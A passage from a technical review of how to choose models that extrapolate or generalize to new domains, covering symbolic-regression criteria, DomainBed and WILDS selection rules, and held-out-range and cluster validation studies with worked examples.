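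### A comparison inside the training range

Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, tested AIC, AICc, BIC and description length on seven known functions. They drew 100 training points for each function and added noise with a standard deviation one tenth that of the function. They made competing formulas by replacing a random part of the true formula with a random expression and refitting the constants. They kept only formulas with a lower training error than the true one, until they had 100 overfitted formulas per function.

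Description length did best overall. Its top few choices had the lowest or nearly the lowest test error on six of the seven functions. On the seventh, it seems to have been too strict, passing over longer formulas that captured the shape better. The true formula's average rank was 5.1 under description length, 6.0 under BIC, 7.4 under AICc, 8.9 under AIC and 61.7 under training error alone. No criterion ranked the true formula first on any function.

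Soltani and colleagues also estimated prediction error by bootstrap, refitting every candidate to 200 simulated datasets. This takes far more computing time, and the true formula's average rank was only 31.7.

The 10,000 test points came from the same intervals as the training points, so the study does not test extrapolation. The pool also suits criteria that penalise complexity heavily, because every rival fits the training data better than the true formula. There is therefore little risk of choosing a formula that is too simple to fit, whereas a real Pareto front contains many such formulas. Soltani and colleagues also gave the likelihood-based criteria the true noise level, which one would normally have to estimate.

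Results on real data are less clear. Soltani and colleagues describe an experiment by Ramlan and others, with 20 real datasets and candidates from actual searches, in which no criterion was reliable throughout. Criteria that emphasised accuracy often led to overfitted formulas, while those that emphasised simplicity often led to formulas that were too crude. Soltani and colleagues suggest that the assumptions about noise may not have suited the data, or that using candidates from actual searches may have affected the results, but they leave the question open.

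### The 2022 competition

A competition at GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation, did include a test of extrapolation, as de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues report in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (2023). The true function was

f(x) = erf(0.22x) + 0.17 sin(5.5x)

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The programs trained on x from −15 to 15 with three levels of noise, and the test range ran from 15 to 40. Nine programs took part in this task, including a version of EQL. Most had poor results, often with a negative R² even at the lowest noise level.

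A negative R² here can mean a small error or a large one. Beyond x = 15, the error function is practically 1, so only the small sine wave still varies. A formula that levels off at exactly 1 and omits the sine has an R² of about 0. One that levels off at 0.9 has an R² of −0.7, and one that predicts zero everywhere has an R² of about −69. The best formulas from one program, QLattice, followed the error function without the sine. Those from another, uDSR, matched part of the training range and were far off beyond it.

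The task was meant to reward programs for choosing the simplest hypothesis that described the training data. But de Franca and colleagues conclude that one cannot expect a program to choose correctly without prior information. *SRBench++*, a later version of their analysis, keeps that conclusion. Both papers also note that no program found a good formula even for the training data. The sine was hard to detect because its amplitude, 0.17, was smaller than the standard deviation of the noise, which was about 0.20 even at the easiest level.

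The competition therefore provides little evidence about selection rules. When Fall and Gaba repeated the task with PySR, the formula it chose had an R² of about −176 in each of five runs, which corresponds to a typical error of 1.6. Selecting by description length was hardly better, with a median R² of −166. Fall and Gaba attribute the failure at least partly to the search.

### The score against the lowest error

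Ramlan and Kronberger (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, ran PySR on six datasets and took two formulas from the Pareto front, one with the best score and one with the lowest training error. They tested the effect of training a "student" model on the real data plus artificial inputs labelled by a "teacher" model.

When the lowest-error formula was the teacher and the formula chosen by the score was the student, the student's extrapolation error fell on every dataset. It fell by 14 percent on the Pollen dataset but only 0.7 percent on a red wine dataset. When the formula chosen by the score was both teacher and student, the student's error fell by 6 percent on Pollen and rose by 1 percent on red wine. This suggests that the lowest-error formulas contained something the simpler ones lacked. The evidence is indirect because the figures measure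 changes after retraining, not the difference in error between the two original formulas.

"Extrapolation" also has a weaker meaning in this study: prediction in the regions where data are sparsest, defined as the lowest tenth of estimated density. These regions can lie between well-covered ones. Ramlan and Kronberger found that models that did well in the dense regions almost always did well in the sparse ones too, and they recommend choosing models by validation in the dense regions. That advice may not apply to a range far beyond all the data.

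### Matching the slope and curvature at the edge

Fall and Gaba's method only checks whether each formula's slope and curvature at the ends of the training range match those of the nearby data. Unlike the derivative bounds of Pfister and Bühlmann, it does not limit how the function may behave beyond that range.

For one input variable, the method fits a parabola to the points nearest each end, ten of them in the main experiments. This gives an estimated slope m̂ and curvature ĉ. Refitting the parabola to 200 random resamples of those points gives their uncertainties, σ_m and σ_c. A formula f with slope m_f and curvature c_f has the mismatch

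D(f) = Σ [(m_f − m̂)²/σ_m² + (c_f − ĉ)²/σ_c²]

where the sum runs over the two ends. The method drops formulas with D above 9.49, as well as any that another formula beats on both mismatch and training error. It then takes the simplest one left. If no formula passes, or if the chosen one has more than ten times the training error of PySR's own choice, it keeps PySR's choice.

In the quadratic example from an earlier section, PySR's reported choice was an exponential (R² of −43.1 in the test range), and the better rival was a sine times a linear term (+0.48). At x = 2, the upper end of the training range, the values were:

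| | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the data | 0.56 ± 0.59 | −0.14 ± 1.22 |
| Exponential | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sine times linear term | 0.70 | 0.22 |

Fall and Gaba call the exponential's curvature inconsistent with the data, but the gap of 1.00 is less than one standard deviation. The mismatch at this end is only 0.9 for the exponential and 0.1 for the product. The training errors are much stronger evidence against the exponential, whose error is 7.3 times the product's. BIC, with the noise level estimated from each fit, favours the product by about 96 points despite its extra constant. The reported PySR rule therefore fails on this example, but other simplicity criteria would have avoided the failure.

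The rule was also probably not PySR's default, which is documented as considering only formulas whose loss is at most 1.5 times the lowest on the front. The product's loss is 0.00139, so that limit is at most 0.0021, and the exponential's loss of 0.0102 is nearly five times as high. Fall and Gaba print only selected rows of the front, but the missing rows could only lower the limit. Their listed settings include the default option, "best", but as documented it would have excluded the exponential.

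They may have used the plain score instead. Even that score favours the product on the three printed rows, by 0.50 to 0.34, but missing rows could change both scores because each depends on the next simpler formula. In any case, the PySR results in their comparisons may be worse than what users would get with the documented default.

The next table gives the share of runs in which the chosen formula had an R² above 0.5 in the test range.

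| Test | PySR, as reported | Description length | Edge matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall and Gaba's benchmark, 100 runs | 14% | 35% | 34% |
| Ten smooth equations, 30 runs | 47% | 53% | 47% |
| 20 SRBench equations, 100 runs | 60% | – | 60% |
| Two or three input variables, 100 runs | 77% | 77% | 76% or 71% |

On their own benchmark, which they built to include formulas that fit well but extrapolate badly, edge matching beat PySR's reported choice on 15 of 20 functions (p = 0.041). One fewer win would have raised p to 0.115. The median R² was still negative, at −0.53, so most of the chosen formulas did worse than always predicting the mean of the test values.

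Description length did just as well as edge matching without using the edge, and the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.41). Fall and Gaba used a simplified version of description length that adds ½ log n for every constant, whatever its size or precision. Edge matching had the higher median R² on sums of a sine and a parabola (0.14 against −3.48), while description length had the higher median on polynomials (0.61 against −0.28). There were only three to five functions of each type, so these differences could be due to chance. Combining the two criteria raised the share of good results to 39 percent, but this gain was not significant across the 20 functions either.

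Edge matching gave no overall gain on equations from SRBench, a standard collection for testing symbolic regression. It won on seven, tied on three and lost on ten. There was plenty of room for improvement, since 49 of the 100 fronts contained both a very bad formula and a good one, compared with 22 on Fall and Gaba's own benchmark. They think good and bad formulas often had similar slopes and curvatures at the edge. For example, the slopes of the cosine and its best-fitting quartic differ by less than 0.002 at x = 1, and their curvatures by less than 0.02, but their values differ by 0.7 at x = 3.

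With several input variables, matching derivatives along each variable's axis reached 76 percent, about the same as description length. In about 40 percent of those runs, the method kept PySR's choice. Matching along random directions reached 71 percent and did worse than description length on 16 of 20 functions (p = 0.012).

### When simplicity favours the right formula

One argument for simplicity is that there are far fewer short formulas than long ones. With five symbols to choose from, there are at most 15,625 formulas with six nodes and about 49 million with eleven. A short formula that closely matches 100 noisy points is therefore less likely than a long one to do so by luck. This is a good reason to distrust long formulas that fit slightly better, and it helps explain the results of Soltani and colleagues.

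A formula can fail to extrapolate even when its good fit is not a lucky match to noise. The parabola in the cosine example is short, and it fits well because it is close to the cosine on [−1, 1], but more points from that interval would not make it accurate at x = 3. Expecting the simplest adequate formula to extrapolate requires assuming that the true formula is short when written in the program's symbols, and that the data are precise enough to rule out shorter approximations.

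Some laws meet the first condition. The losses of the electric machine in the EQL experiments followed a quadratic with six constants, and a normal curve needs only seven symbols. But compactness depends on the available symbols. If tan is one of them, tan(x) takes 1.4 nats to describe. Otherwise, one has to write sin(x)/cos(x), which takes 6.9. Desmond explains that description length (DL) corresponds to a Bayesian calculation in which a formula's probability is proportional to e^(−DL), so leaving tan out makes the same function 256 times less probable before any data are considered.

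That probability is a choice, and Desmond uses an example from cosmology to show how much it can matter. Desmond searched for the energy curve that drove inflation, a brief and very rapid expansion of the early universe, using only three measured quantities. The standard symbol count favoured exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which Desmond considers unlikely to come from a sensible physical theory. Desmond then replaced the symbol count with probabilities learned from published theories of inflation, which are higher for combinations of operators that physicists have used before. For the same measurements, the top-ranked formula became θ₀(θ₁ + log(φ)²) under one set of operators and θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) under another.

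Limited data can also lead to the wrong formula when the accepted law is fairly short. Desmond searched for a formula relating the universe's expansion rate H to redshift z, which is larger for light from earlier times. In the standard model, H² is proportional to Ω_Λ + Ω_m(1 + z)³, where the two constants are the shares of dark energy and matter. Scoring by description length favoured (1 + z)² over the standard formula by 1,240 to 1 on one dataset, and (1 + z)^(1 + z) by 136 to 1 on another.

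The three formulas behave similarly over the observed redshifts but diverge quickly outside that range. At z = 9, with matter at 30 percent of today's total density, the standard formula puts H² at about 300 times its present value, the first alternative at 100 times, and the second at 10 billion times. Desmond does not take the high odds as evidence against the standard model. With limited data, the complexity terms outweigh the small differences in fit, so shorter formulas score better.

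A simulation with a known answer tested this explanation. Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, studied how the total acceleration in galaxies depends on the part due to visible matter. The theory MOND predicts that when the visible part is very small, the total varies with its square root. On the real data, formulas in which the total instead levels off at a constant had a probability of almost 1 when judged by description length.

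Desmond and colleagues then generated artificial data from a MOND formula, with the range and uncertainties of the real measurements. Description length again gave almost all the probability to a constant limit, although the formula used to generate the data followed the square root. They conclude that the real data can neither establish nor rule out such a law.

Anyone with a plausible law in mind can run the same check before relying on a simplicity criterion. They simulate data from that law with the real sample size, range and noise, repeat the search, and see whether the formula the criterion selects behaves like the law in the target regime. If it doesn't, the criterion's choice on the real data is no reason to reject the law.

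## Benchmarks that hold out whole domains

Researchers can't simulate sketches or X-rays from a short equation, so they test selection rules for image and text classifiers on existing domains. They treat one domain as the target, apply each rule to the others, and compare how accurate the chosen models are on the target. The best-known benchmark of this kind is DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built in 2020, mainly to compare training algorithms. They argued that the comparison also depends on the selection rule, so they tested three rules.

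### Three rules on four domains

PACS is a collection of pictures in four domains: art, cartoons, photos and sketches. Suppose sketches are the target and there are 20 configurations to choose from, each a set of training settings such as the learning rate.

Source validation sets aside a fifth of the pictures in each of the other three domains and trains one model per configuration on the rest. It picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-out pictures. This takes 20 training runs and assumes that the target data resemble the source data.

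Domain hold-out, or leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, trains three models per configuration, each on two of the three training domains, and tests each model on the domain it omitted. For example, one model is trained on cartoons and photos and tested on art. The rule picks the configuration with the highest average accuracy on the omitted domains and retrains it on all three. With 20 configurations, this takes 3 × 20 + 1 = 61 runs. The method assumes that all four domains are draws from one population of domains, so that accuracy on the omitted domains indicates accuracy on the fourth.

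Oracle selection trains the same 20 models as source validation but picks the one with the highest accuracy on labelled sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow one query per configuration, so they compare only the final version of each model and rule out early stopping. They point out that this limit can make oracle results pessimistic.

The rules can all disagree, as in this made-up example with three of the configurations (accuracies in percent):

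| Configuration | Source validation | Art omitted | Cartoons omitted | Photos omitted | Average of the three | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 96 | 70 | 62 | 90 | 74 | 72 |
| Q | 95 | 74 | 68 | 89 | 77 | 70 |
| R | 93 | 72 | 71 | 85 | 76 | 75 |

Source validation picks P, with a regret of 3 points. Domain hold-out picks Q, with a regret of 5, and oracle selection picks R.

### What DomainBed found in 2020

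Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine training algorithms on seven image datasets, using each domain in turn as the target. They tried 20 random configurations for each algorithm and target, and repeated the study three times. The table gives the average target accuracy for ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all source data.

| Dataset | Source validation | Domain hold-out | Oracle selection |
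|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |

Source validation did at least as well as domain hold-out on every dataset. But most of the 3.2-point difference in the averages comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset. On the other six, the average difference is 0.8 points, and several individual differences are within the margin of error.

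Oracle selection added about two points on average and 5.5 on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photos from four camera locations. The candidate pools there contained clearly better models than the ones source validation selected. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore did not conclude that source validation is the right rule.

Under each of the three rules, none of the eight specialised algorithms beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Many earlier papers had reported gains, but some did not explain how their settings were chosen, so the choice may have relied on target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete and whoever proposes the algorithm should specify the rule. They also asked researchers to label oracle results as such and state how they limited access to the target data.

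### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in two classes, coloured red or green. The digit's shape matches the label 75 percent of the time in every domain. The colour matches the label 90 percent of the time in one domain, 80 percent in another and only 10 percent in the third. Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) describe this design in *WOODS* and build similar tasks from time series.

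If the 10 percent domain is the target, a model that classifies by colour is about 85 percent accurate on the sources and 10 percent on the target. A model that classifies by shape is 75 percent accurate on both. Source validation and domain hold-out both select the colour model.

Domain hold-out can also fail when the target is one of the other domains, such as the 90 percent domain. A model trained on both sources learns to use shape, because colour usually matches the label in one source and contradicts it in the other. But domain hold-out trains each model on only one source, where colour predicts the label better than shape does. These models are right only 10 or 20 percent of the time on the omitted domain. A configuration that guesses at random scores 50 percent, so domain hold-out ranks it higher.

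If this happens for both targets, the average accuracy over the three targets should be about (50 + 50 + 10)/3 = 37 percent for domain hold-out and (75 + 75 + 10)/3 = 53 percent for source validation. These are close to the reported 34.2 and 52.0 percent.

The selection rule also affected which algorithm looked best. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features whose best use differs between domains, which should discourage reliance on colour. On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 70.2 percent with oracle selection, against 58.5 for ordinary training, but only 51.8 percent with source validation, against 52.0 for ordinary training. A setting that makes IRM ignore colour lowers accuracy on the sources, so source validation tends not to select it.

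### Validation on a third domain

Another option is to reserve a labelled domain, separate from the target, just for choosing the model. This needs no extra training runs, but it leaves less data for training.

*WILDS* (2020), which introduced the real-world datasets mentioned earlier, uses this rule by default. For the wildlife photos in iWildCam, it assigns 243 cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to the final test. The paper compares this rule with source validation on six datasets. Third-domain validation raised accuracy from 65.8 to 70.3 percent on tumour images from a new hospital, but the results varied so much between training runs that the gain is less than twice its standard error. It also raised the score on iWildCam from 29.8 to 31.0 and on satellite images from 31.9 to 32.8, and made no difference on the other three.

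*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) tested two of the same datasets and found third-domain validation slightly better on the tumour images. On iWildCam, source validation gave the best result, the reverse of what *WILDS* found.

*WILDS* suggests that its results differ from DomainBed's partly because its datasets tend to have many more domains, while DomainBed's have a few that can be very different, such as cartoons and photos. The procedures also differ, in that third-domain validation scores the final model, while domain hold-out scores models trained on fewer domains. This difference matters most when there are few source domains.

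Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, preferred third-domain validation to domain hold-out for this reason and because domain hold-out takes more computation as the number of source domains grows. They state that third-domain validation assumes that models that do well on the validation domain also do well on the target.

### When a held-out domain resembles the target

This assumption is plausible for the wildlife cameras because *WILDS* divided them at random, so the test cameras come from the same population as the validation cameras. The same might be true of a new hospital that serves similar patients with similar equipment. The assumption is less plausible for PACS, where researchers picked four styles by hand. A configuration that transfers well from photos and cartoons to art may not transfer well to sketches.

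Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a target can differ from the sources. In *diversity shift*, some features appear only in the target or only in the sources, such as the lines of a sketch. In *correlation shift*, the same features appear in both, but their relationship with the label changes, as with colour in Colored MNIST. They warn against source validation under correlation shift, because a model may reach very high accuracy on the sources by relying on a misleading feature. Their method for measuring the two shifts needs labelled examples from the target, so it cannot help choose a model before those labels are available.

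A validation domain can help even if it does not closely resemble the target, as long as it breaks the misleading pattern in the training data. For example, Ye and colleagues arranged photos from the NICO dataset so that most training animals appear in forests or on grass, and most training vehicles on snow or beaches. A classifier that looks only at the background would be right 98 and 95 percent of the time in the two training domains. It would be right 50 percent of the time in the validation domain, where animals and vehicles are equally common in every setting, and 10 percent in the target, where the pattern is reversed. Testing on a held-out training domain would therefore not reveal that the classifier relies on the background, but testing on the validation domain would.

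Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, use a similar design with medical data. They add a noisy copy of the diagnosis as a feature. In one version, the copy is correct for 80 to 100 percent of patients in the training domains, 50 percent in the validation domain and 10 percent in the target. They describe the validation domain as providing limited information from a setting closer to where doctors will use the model. With real data, someone would have to know, or guess correctly, which pattern might change.

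### A score that rewards consistency

Average accuracy on omitted domains can hide a very poor result on one of them. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a score that gives extra weight to the worst domain:

score = ½ × (average accuracy on the omitted domains) + ½ × (lowest of those accuracies)

In the made-up example, the scores are 68 for P, 72.5 for Q and 73.5 for R. R scores highest because its worst result is 71 percent, compared with 68 percent for Q.

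Zaveri compared this score with source validation on PACS and on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. The review categories were books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. Zaveri combined each rule with both random search and particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of configurations towards the best ones found so far. Each combination was run ten times per target, with 100 configurations tried in each search. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in each class.

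With particle swarm optimisation, the consistency score changed target accuracy by −0.121 points on PACS (95 percent interval −1.025 to +0.828) and by −0.344 points on the reviews (−0.651 to −0.045). It did worse than source validation in five of ten repetitions on PACS and nine of ten on the reviews. With random search, it also did worse on both datasets.

The consistency score also gave little improvement on the weakest targets. Accuracy on sketches, the hardest PACS domain, rose by only 0.2 points. Among the review domains, electronics had the largest loss, at 1.1 points. A lack of training runs cannot explain these results, because the consistency score already used three times as many as source validation for the same number of configurations.

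After seeing these results, Zaveri tried giving the average three quarters of the weight and the minimum one quarter. This gained 0.310 points over source validation on PACS but lost 0.408 on the reviews. The gain came mainly from sketches, and the new score beat source validation in only four of ten repetitions.

### A rule frozen before the test

For a second study, Zaveri fixed a pool of 64 configurations and used two datasets, VLCS (photos) and Office-Home, to develop a better rule. Each dataset has four domains. Zaveri measured the accuracy of all 64 configurations on each of the eight targets, so the regret of any rule could be calculated.

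On Office-Home, average accuracy on held-out domains correlated slightly better with target accuracy than source validation did (rank correlation 0.98 against 0.94), but on VLCS it correlated less well (0.67 against 0.81). Across both datasets, average regret was 2.06 points for domain hold-out and 0.94 for source validation.

The new rule combines the two sources of information. It first keeps the 16 configurations with the highest source validation accuracy. Among these, it picks the one with the highest

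R = average accuracy on the omitted domains − standard deviation of those accuracies

Zaveri calculated R separately for each of three training runs with different random seeds and averaged the results. In the made-up example, R is 62.2 for configuration P, 68.2 for configuration Q and 69.6 for configuration R, so configuration R would win. But if the shortlist held only two configurations, those would be P and Q, and Q would win.

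Zaveri then froze the rule and tested it on two datasets not used to design it. Terra Incognita has four camera locations, and SVIRO has computer-generated pictures of the back seats of ten car models, which made 14 new targets in total. For each target, Zaveri averaged the results of five training runs of each configuration chosen by source validation or the frozen rule.

| Target | Source validation | Frozen rule | Difference |
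|---|---|---|---|
| Location 100 | 30.762 | 30.104 | −0.658 |
| Location 38 | 20.433 | 23.158 | +2.725 |
| Location 43 | 23.035 | 23.127 | +0.091 |
| Location 46 | 22.031 | 21.647 | −0.383 |
| A-Class | 98.953 | 98.691 | −0.262 |
| Escape | 98.607 | 97.954 | −0.654 |
| Hilux | 96.887 | 97.039 | +0.151 |
| i3 | 85.915 | 85.791 | −0.125 |
| Lexus | 98.198 | 98.131 | −0.068 |
| Tesla | 97.404 | 96.770 | −0.634 |
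| Tiguan | 84.297 | 85.329 | +1.032 |
| Tucson | 95.231 | 97.784 | +2.553 |
| X5 | 93.714 | 89.443 | −4.272 |
| Zoe | 95.483 | 95.254 | −0.229 |

The frozen rule did better on five targets and worse on nine. It gained 0.444 points on Terra Incognita and lost 0.251 on SVIRO. The planned average difference, which weights each dataset equally, is +0.097 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.685 to +0.960. Weighting each target equally would change the average to −0.05. Leaving out Location 38 alone would also make the planned average negative.

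All 14 configurations chosen by the frozen rule had a higher R than the ones chosen by source validation, but only five were more accurate on the target. Scoring the shortlists for the rule took 4,896 training runs, on top of the 2,688 needed for source validation.

Freezing the rule keeps the test results from influencing its design. Otherwise luck could make it look better than it is, as with the 100 equally accurate classifiers in an earlier section. Suppose someone tries nine rules that are all exactly as good as source validation. If each measured difference has a standard error of 0.42 points, about the same as in the frozen test, and the errors are independent, the best of the nine will appear to beat source validation by about 0.6 points on average.

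Zaveri's later analysis of nine alternatives to source validation on all four datasets shows how such a choice can go wrong. Zaveri repeatedly picked the rule with the best average on three datasets, with source validation among the options, and applied it to the fourth. The chosen rules lost 0.425 points there on average, mostly because of a loss of 1.857 on VLCS. Zaveri had already seen all the results, so this was not a fresh test like the frozen one.

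### Why the result does not prove equivalence

The frozen test showed neither that the new rule is better nor that the two rules are equally good. The interval includes anything from an average loss of about 0.7 points to a gain of almost a point. Differences of that size matter because algorithms compared on DomainBed often differ by less than a point. The five wins and nine losses are also weak evidence of a difference, since two equally good rules would produce a split at least that uneven about 42 percent of the time.

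As in the earlier comparison of constraints with labels, claiming equivalence would require a limit on the difference, set in advance. If that limit were half a point, a study would need roughly six times as many targets to have a good chance of showing equivalence, assuming they varied as much as these 14. Even then, the conclusion would apply only to similar datasets and models. Zaveri used one pretrained image network, trained only part of it, and stopped after 200 updates.

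Random variation in training adds to the uncertainty. On 11 of the 14 targets, the frozen rule's choice was better in some of the five training runs and worse in others.

Zaveri offers several possible reasons why the domain-aware scores did not help, without claiming to have established any of them:

- The differences among the sources may not resemble the difference between the sources and the target.
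- The models used for scoring train on one domain fewer than the final model, so the best settings for them may not be the best for the final model. With three sources, they lose a third of the domains.
- The minimum and the standard deviation are sensitive to noise when there are only a few domains.
- A score can separate good configurations from bad ones but still put the best few in the wrong order.

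The second reason seems less likely for SVIRO, where the scoring models trained on eight car models instead of nine. The frozen rule still lost on seven of the ten targets there.

### New combinations of familiar attributes

A model may recognise every shape and every colour but fail on a combination absent from its training data. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, using pictures whose attributes they knew exactly. In an additional test, they used records of more than 3,600 training runs on five datasets to compare ways to choose among the versions of a model saved during training.

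Source validation measured accuracy on new pictures of combinations seen in training. The alternative measured accuracy on one combination that was in neither the training set nor the test set. Versions chosen by source validation were on average 9.26 percentage points less accurate on the test combinations than the best version in the same run. Choosing by the left-out combination increased this gap to 9.97 points. A weighted mix of the two measures also did slightly worse than source validation.

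Source validation was usually the better guide, but its advantage was small compared with the remaining gap to the oracle. The oracle here had access to every saved version, unlike DomainBed's, so the 9.26-point gap is not directly comparable with DomainBed's two-point gap.

Source validation often cannot separate the candidates. On I-RAVEN, a set of simple geometric figures, the networks DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-small both scored 100 percent on familiar combinations. On the left-out combination, DenseNet-201 scored 81 percent and ConvNeXt-small 69. But on the test combinations, DenseNet-201 scored only 25 percent, while ConvNeXt-small again scored 69. These results show how misleading a single left-out combination can be, although they are averages over many runs and compare networks rather than saved versions.

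### Estimating error with held-out datasets

Researchers can also hold out whole datasets to estimate a model's error. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets to train classifiers to recognise malicious prompts to language models, and measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. A classifier based on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out of training. The study did not test which procedure would choose the better classifier.

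## Studies that hold out the edge of a range

When the boundary between the training and target regimes is numeric, one can hold out the end of the range instead of a domain. The candidates are fitted to the inner part of the data and then tested on the outer part. This is the closest available imitation of numeric extrapolation, but it covers only the distance that the existing data span. It has six steps:

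1. Pick a cut-off, such as a size or temperature, and set aside every point beyond it.
2. Fit each candidate to the remaining inner points.
3. Check that the inner points pin down each candidate's constants, and that the candidates' predictions for the outer points differ by more than the noise. If not, move the cut-off.
4. Measure each candidate's error on the outer points without refitting.
5. Choose the candidate with the lowest error.
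6. Refit that candidate to all the data and use it in the target regime.

### A line and a saturating curve

Suppose the measurements at x = 2, 3 and 4 are 6.2, 7.7 and 9.2, and we need a prediction at x = 12. The two candidates are the straight line a + bx and the curve a − b/x, which levels off at a. The line fits better, because it passes through all three points exactly, while the best-fitting curve, 11.9 − 11.6/x, has a root-mean-square error of 0.23.

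Two further measurements, at x = 5 and 6, serve as the outer part. The table shows two possible true functions. One is 12 − 12/x, and the other rises by 1.5 per unit of x until x = 7 and then stays at 13.7.

| | Bend within the data | Bend beyond the data |
|---|---|---|
| Measured at x = 5 and 6 | 9.5, 10.1 | 10.8, 12.1 |
| Line's error on these points | 1.71 | 0.10 |
| Curve's error on these points | 0.12 | 1.75 |
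| Choice | Curve | Line |
| Line's prediction at x = 12, after refitting | 16.2 | 21.1 |
| Curve's prediction at x = 12, after refitting | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| True value at x = 12 | 11.0 | 13.7 |

In the first case, the outer points correct the mistaken preference for the line. In the second, the rule picks the line, which is off by 7.4 at x = 12, while the curve is off by only 1.0. More precise measurements at x = 5 and x = 6 would only strengthen the evidence for the line, because the function has not started to bend there.

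### The generalization criterion

Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, formalised this procedure for psychology and credited the idea to a 1951 paper by Mosier. They argue that ordinary cross-validation adds little when samples are large. Two random halves of a large sample have nearly the same averages, so the model that fits one half best, which tends to be the most flexible, almost always fits the other best too. Testing on a new range of conditions can still distinguish the models.

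They demonstrated this with simulated choices between two gambles, generated by a psychological model whose constants they had fitted to real students' choices. Seventeen conditions with small to medium payoffs formed the inner part, and 12 with large payoffs formed the outer part. They simulated 2,000 choices per condition and repeated this 55 times. The table gives average scores relative to the model that generated the data, and lower scores are better.

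| Candidate | Fitted constants | AIC, inner part | Misfit, outer part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversimplified | 1 | 841 | 6,420 |
| Overly complex | 6 | 45 | 74,216 |
| Principled | 2 | 177 | 272 |

AIC selects the complex model, which does worse on large payoffs than even the oversimplified one. The principled model does best there because it is the only one that includes the effect of variability. When the outcomes of two gambles vary more, people distinguish less sharply between them. The principled model is still wrong in detail, since it treats the value of money as linear. Testing on held-out large payoffs can therefore identify a useful model even when none of the candidates is fully correct.

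Busemeyer and Wang state the method's main assumption, that a model's constants keep the same values in both ranges. The method fails in the second case of the line example because the slope of 1.5 stops applying at x = 7. Busemeyer and Wang also warn that the method places heavy demands on the design, since the inner part has to determine the constants precisely and the outer part has to separate the candidates.

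### Clusters and sorted properties

Materials scientists often want to predict the properties of compounds unlike any they have measured. Their datasets tend to contain many variants of a few successful materials, so a random split puts close relatives of most test materials in the training set. Meredig, Antono and colleagues (2018), in *Can machine learning identify the next high-temperature superconductor*, proposed leave-one-cluster-out validation to deal with this. The method resembles domain hold-out, except that an algorithm chooses the groups, dividing the materials into 2 to 10 clusters by similarity of their inputs. Each cluster in turn serves as the test set.

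One of the three models compared was a nearest-neighbour model, which returns the measured value of the most similar training material. The figures are median correlations between predicted and actual values.

| Dataset | Test set | Random forest | Nearest neighbour | Linear (ridge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors | Random | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Superconductors | Cluster | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
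| Thermoelectrics | Random | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Thermoelectrics | Cluster | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Steel fatigue strength | Random | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Steel fatigue strength | Cluster | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.41 |

On superconductors, the choice of split changes which model looks best. The random forest leads on random test sets, but the nearest-neighbour model leads on held-out clusters, even though it cannot predict a value above the highest in its training data. With random splits, the model predicted a suitably high critical temperature for yttrium barium copper oxide, a well-known high-temperature superconductor, but it predicted a below-average one when the compound's whole cluster was missing from training.

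The study shows that random splits overstate accuracy on new kinds of material. It does not show that cluster hold-out chooses better models, because that would require comparing the chosen models on a further set of new materials. Citrine Informatics, where Meredig and several co-authors worked, still uses cluster hold-out. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a paper about the company's software, repeats the argument that random splits can overestimate performance in a real search for materials.

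Forward cross-validation tests the edge of the output range, whereas a held-out cluster can lie between other clusters and so not test the edge of any range. Xiong, Cui and colleagues (2020) developed the method in *Evaluating explorative prediction power of machine learning algorithms for materials discovery*, for finding materials with extreme properties. It sorts the materials by the property of interest, trains a model on the lower values and tests it on the next group up. The project's code page, *K-fold-m-step Forward Cross-validation (kmFCV) for Materials Discovery*, reports that models that scored well in standard cross-validation had very little power to extrapolate.

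Some of that weakness follows from the design of the test. A random forest averages training values, so it cannot predict anything above the highest of them. Sorting by a noisy output also biases the test against models of the right form. Materials whose measurements came out high by chance end up in the test set rather than the training set, which flattens the fitted trend and inflates the test values. A low score can therefore come from the sorting as well as from a poor model.

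### Hold-outs that are easier than they look

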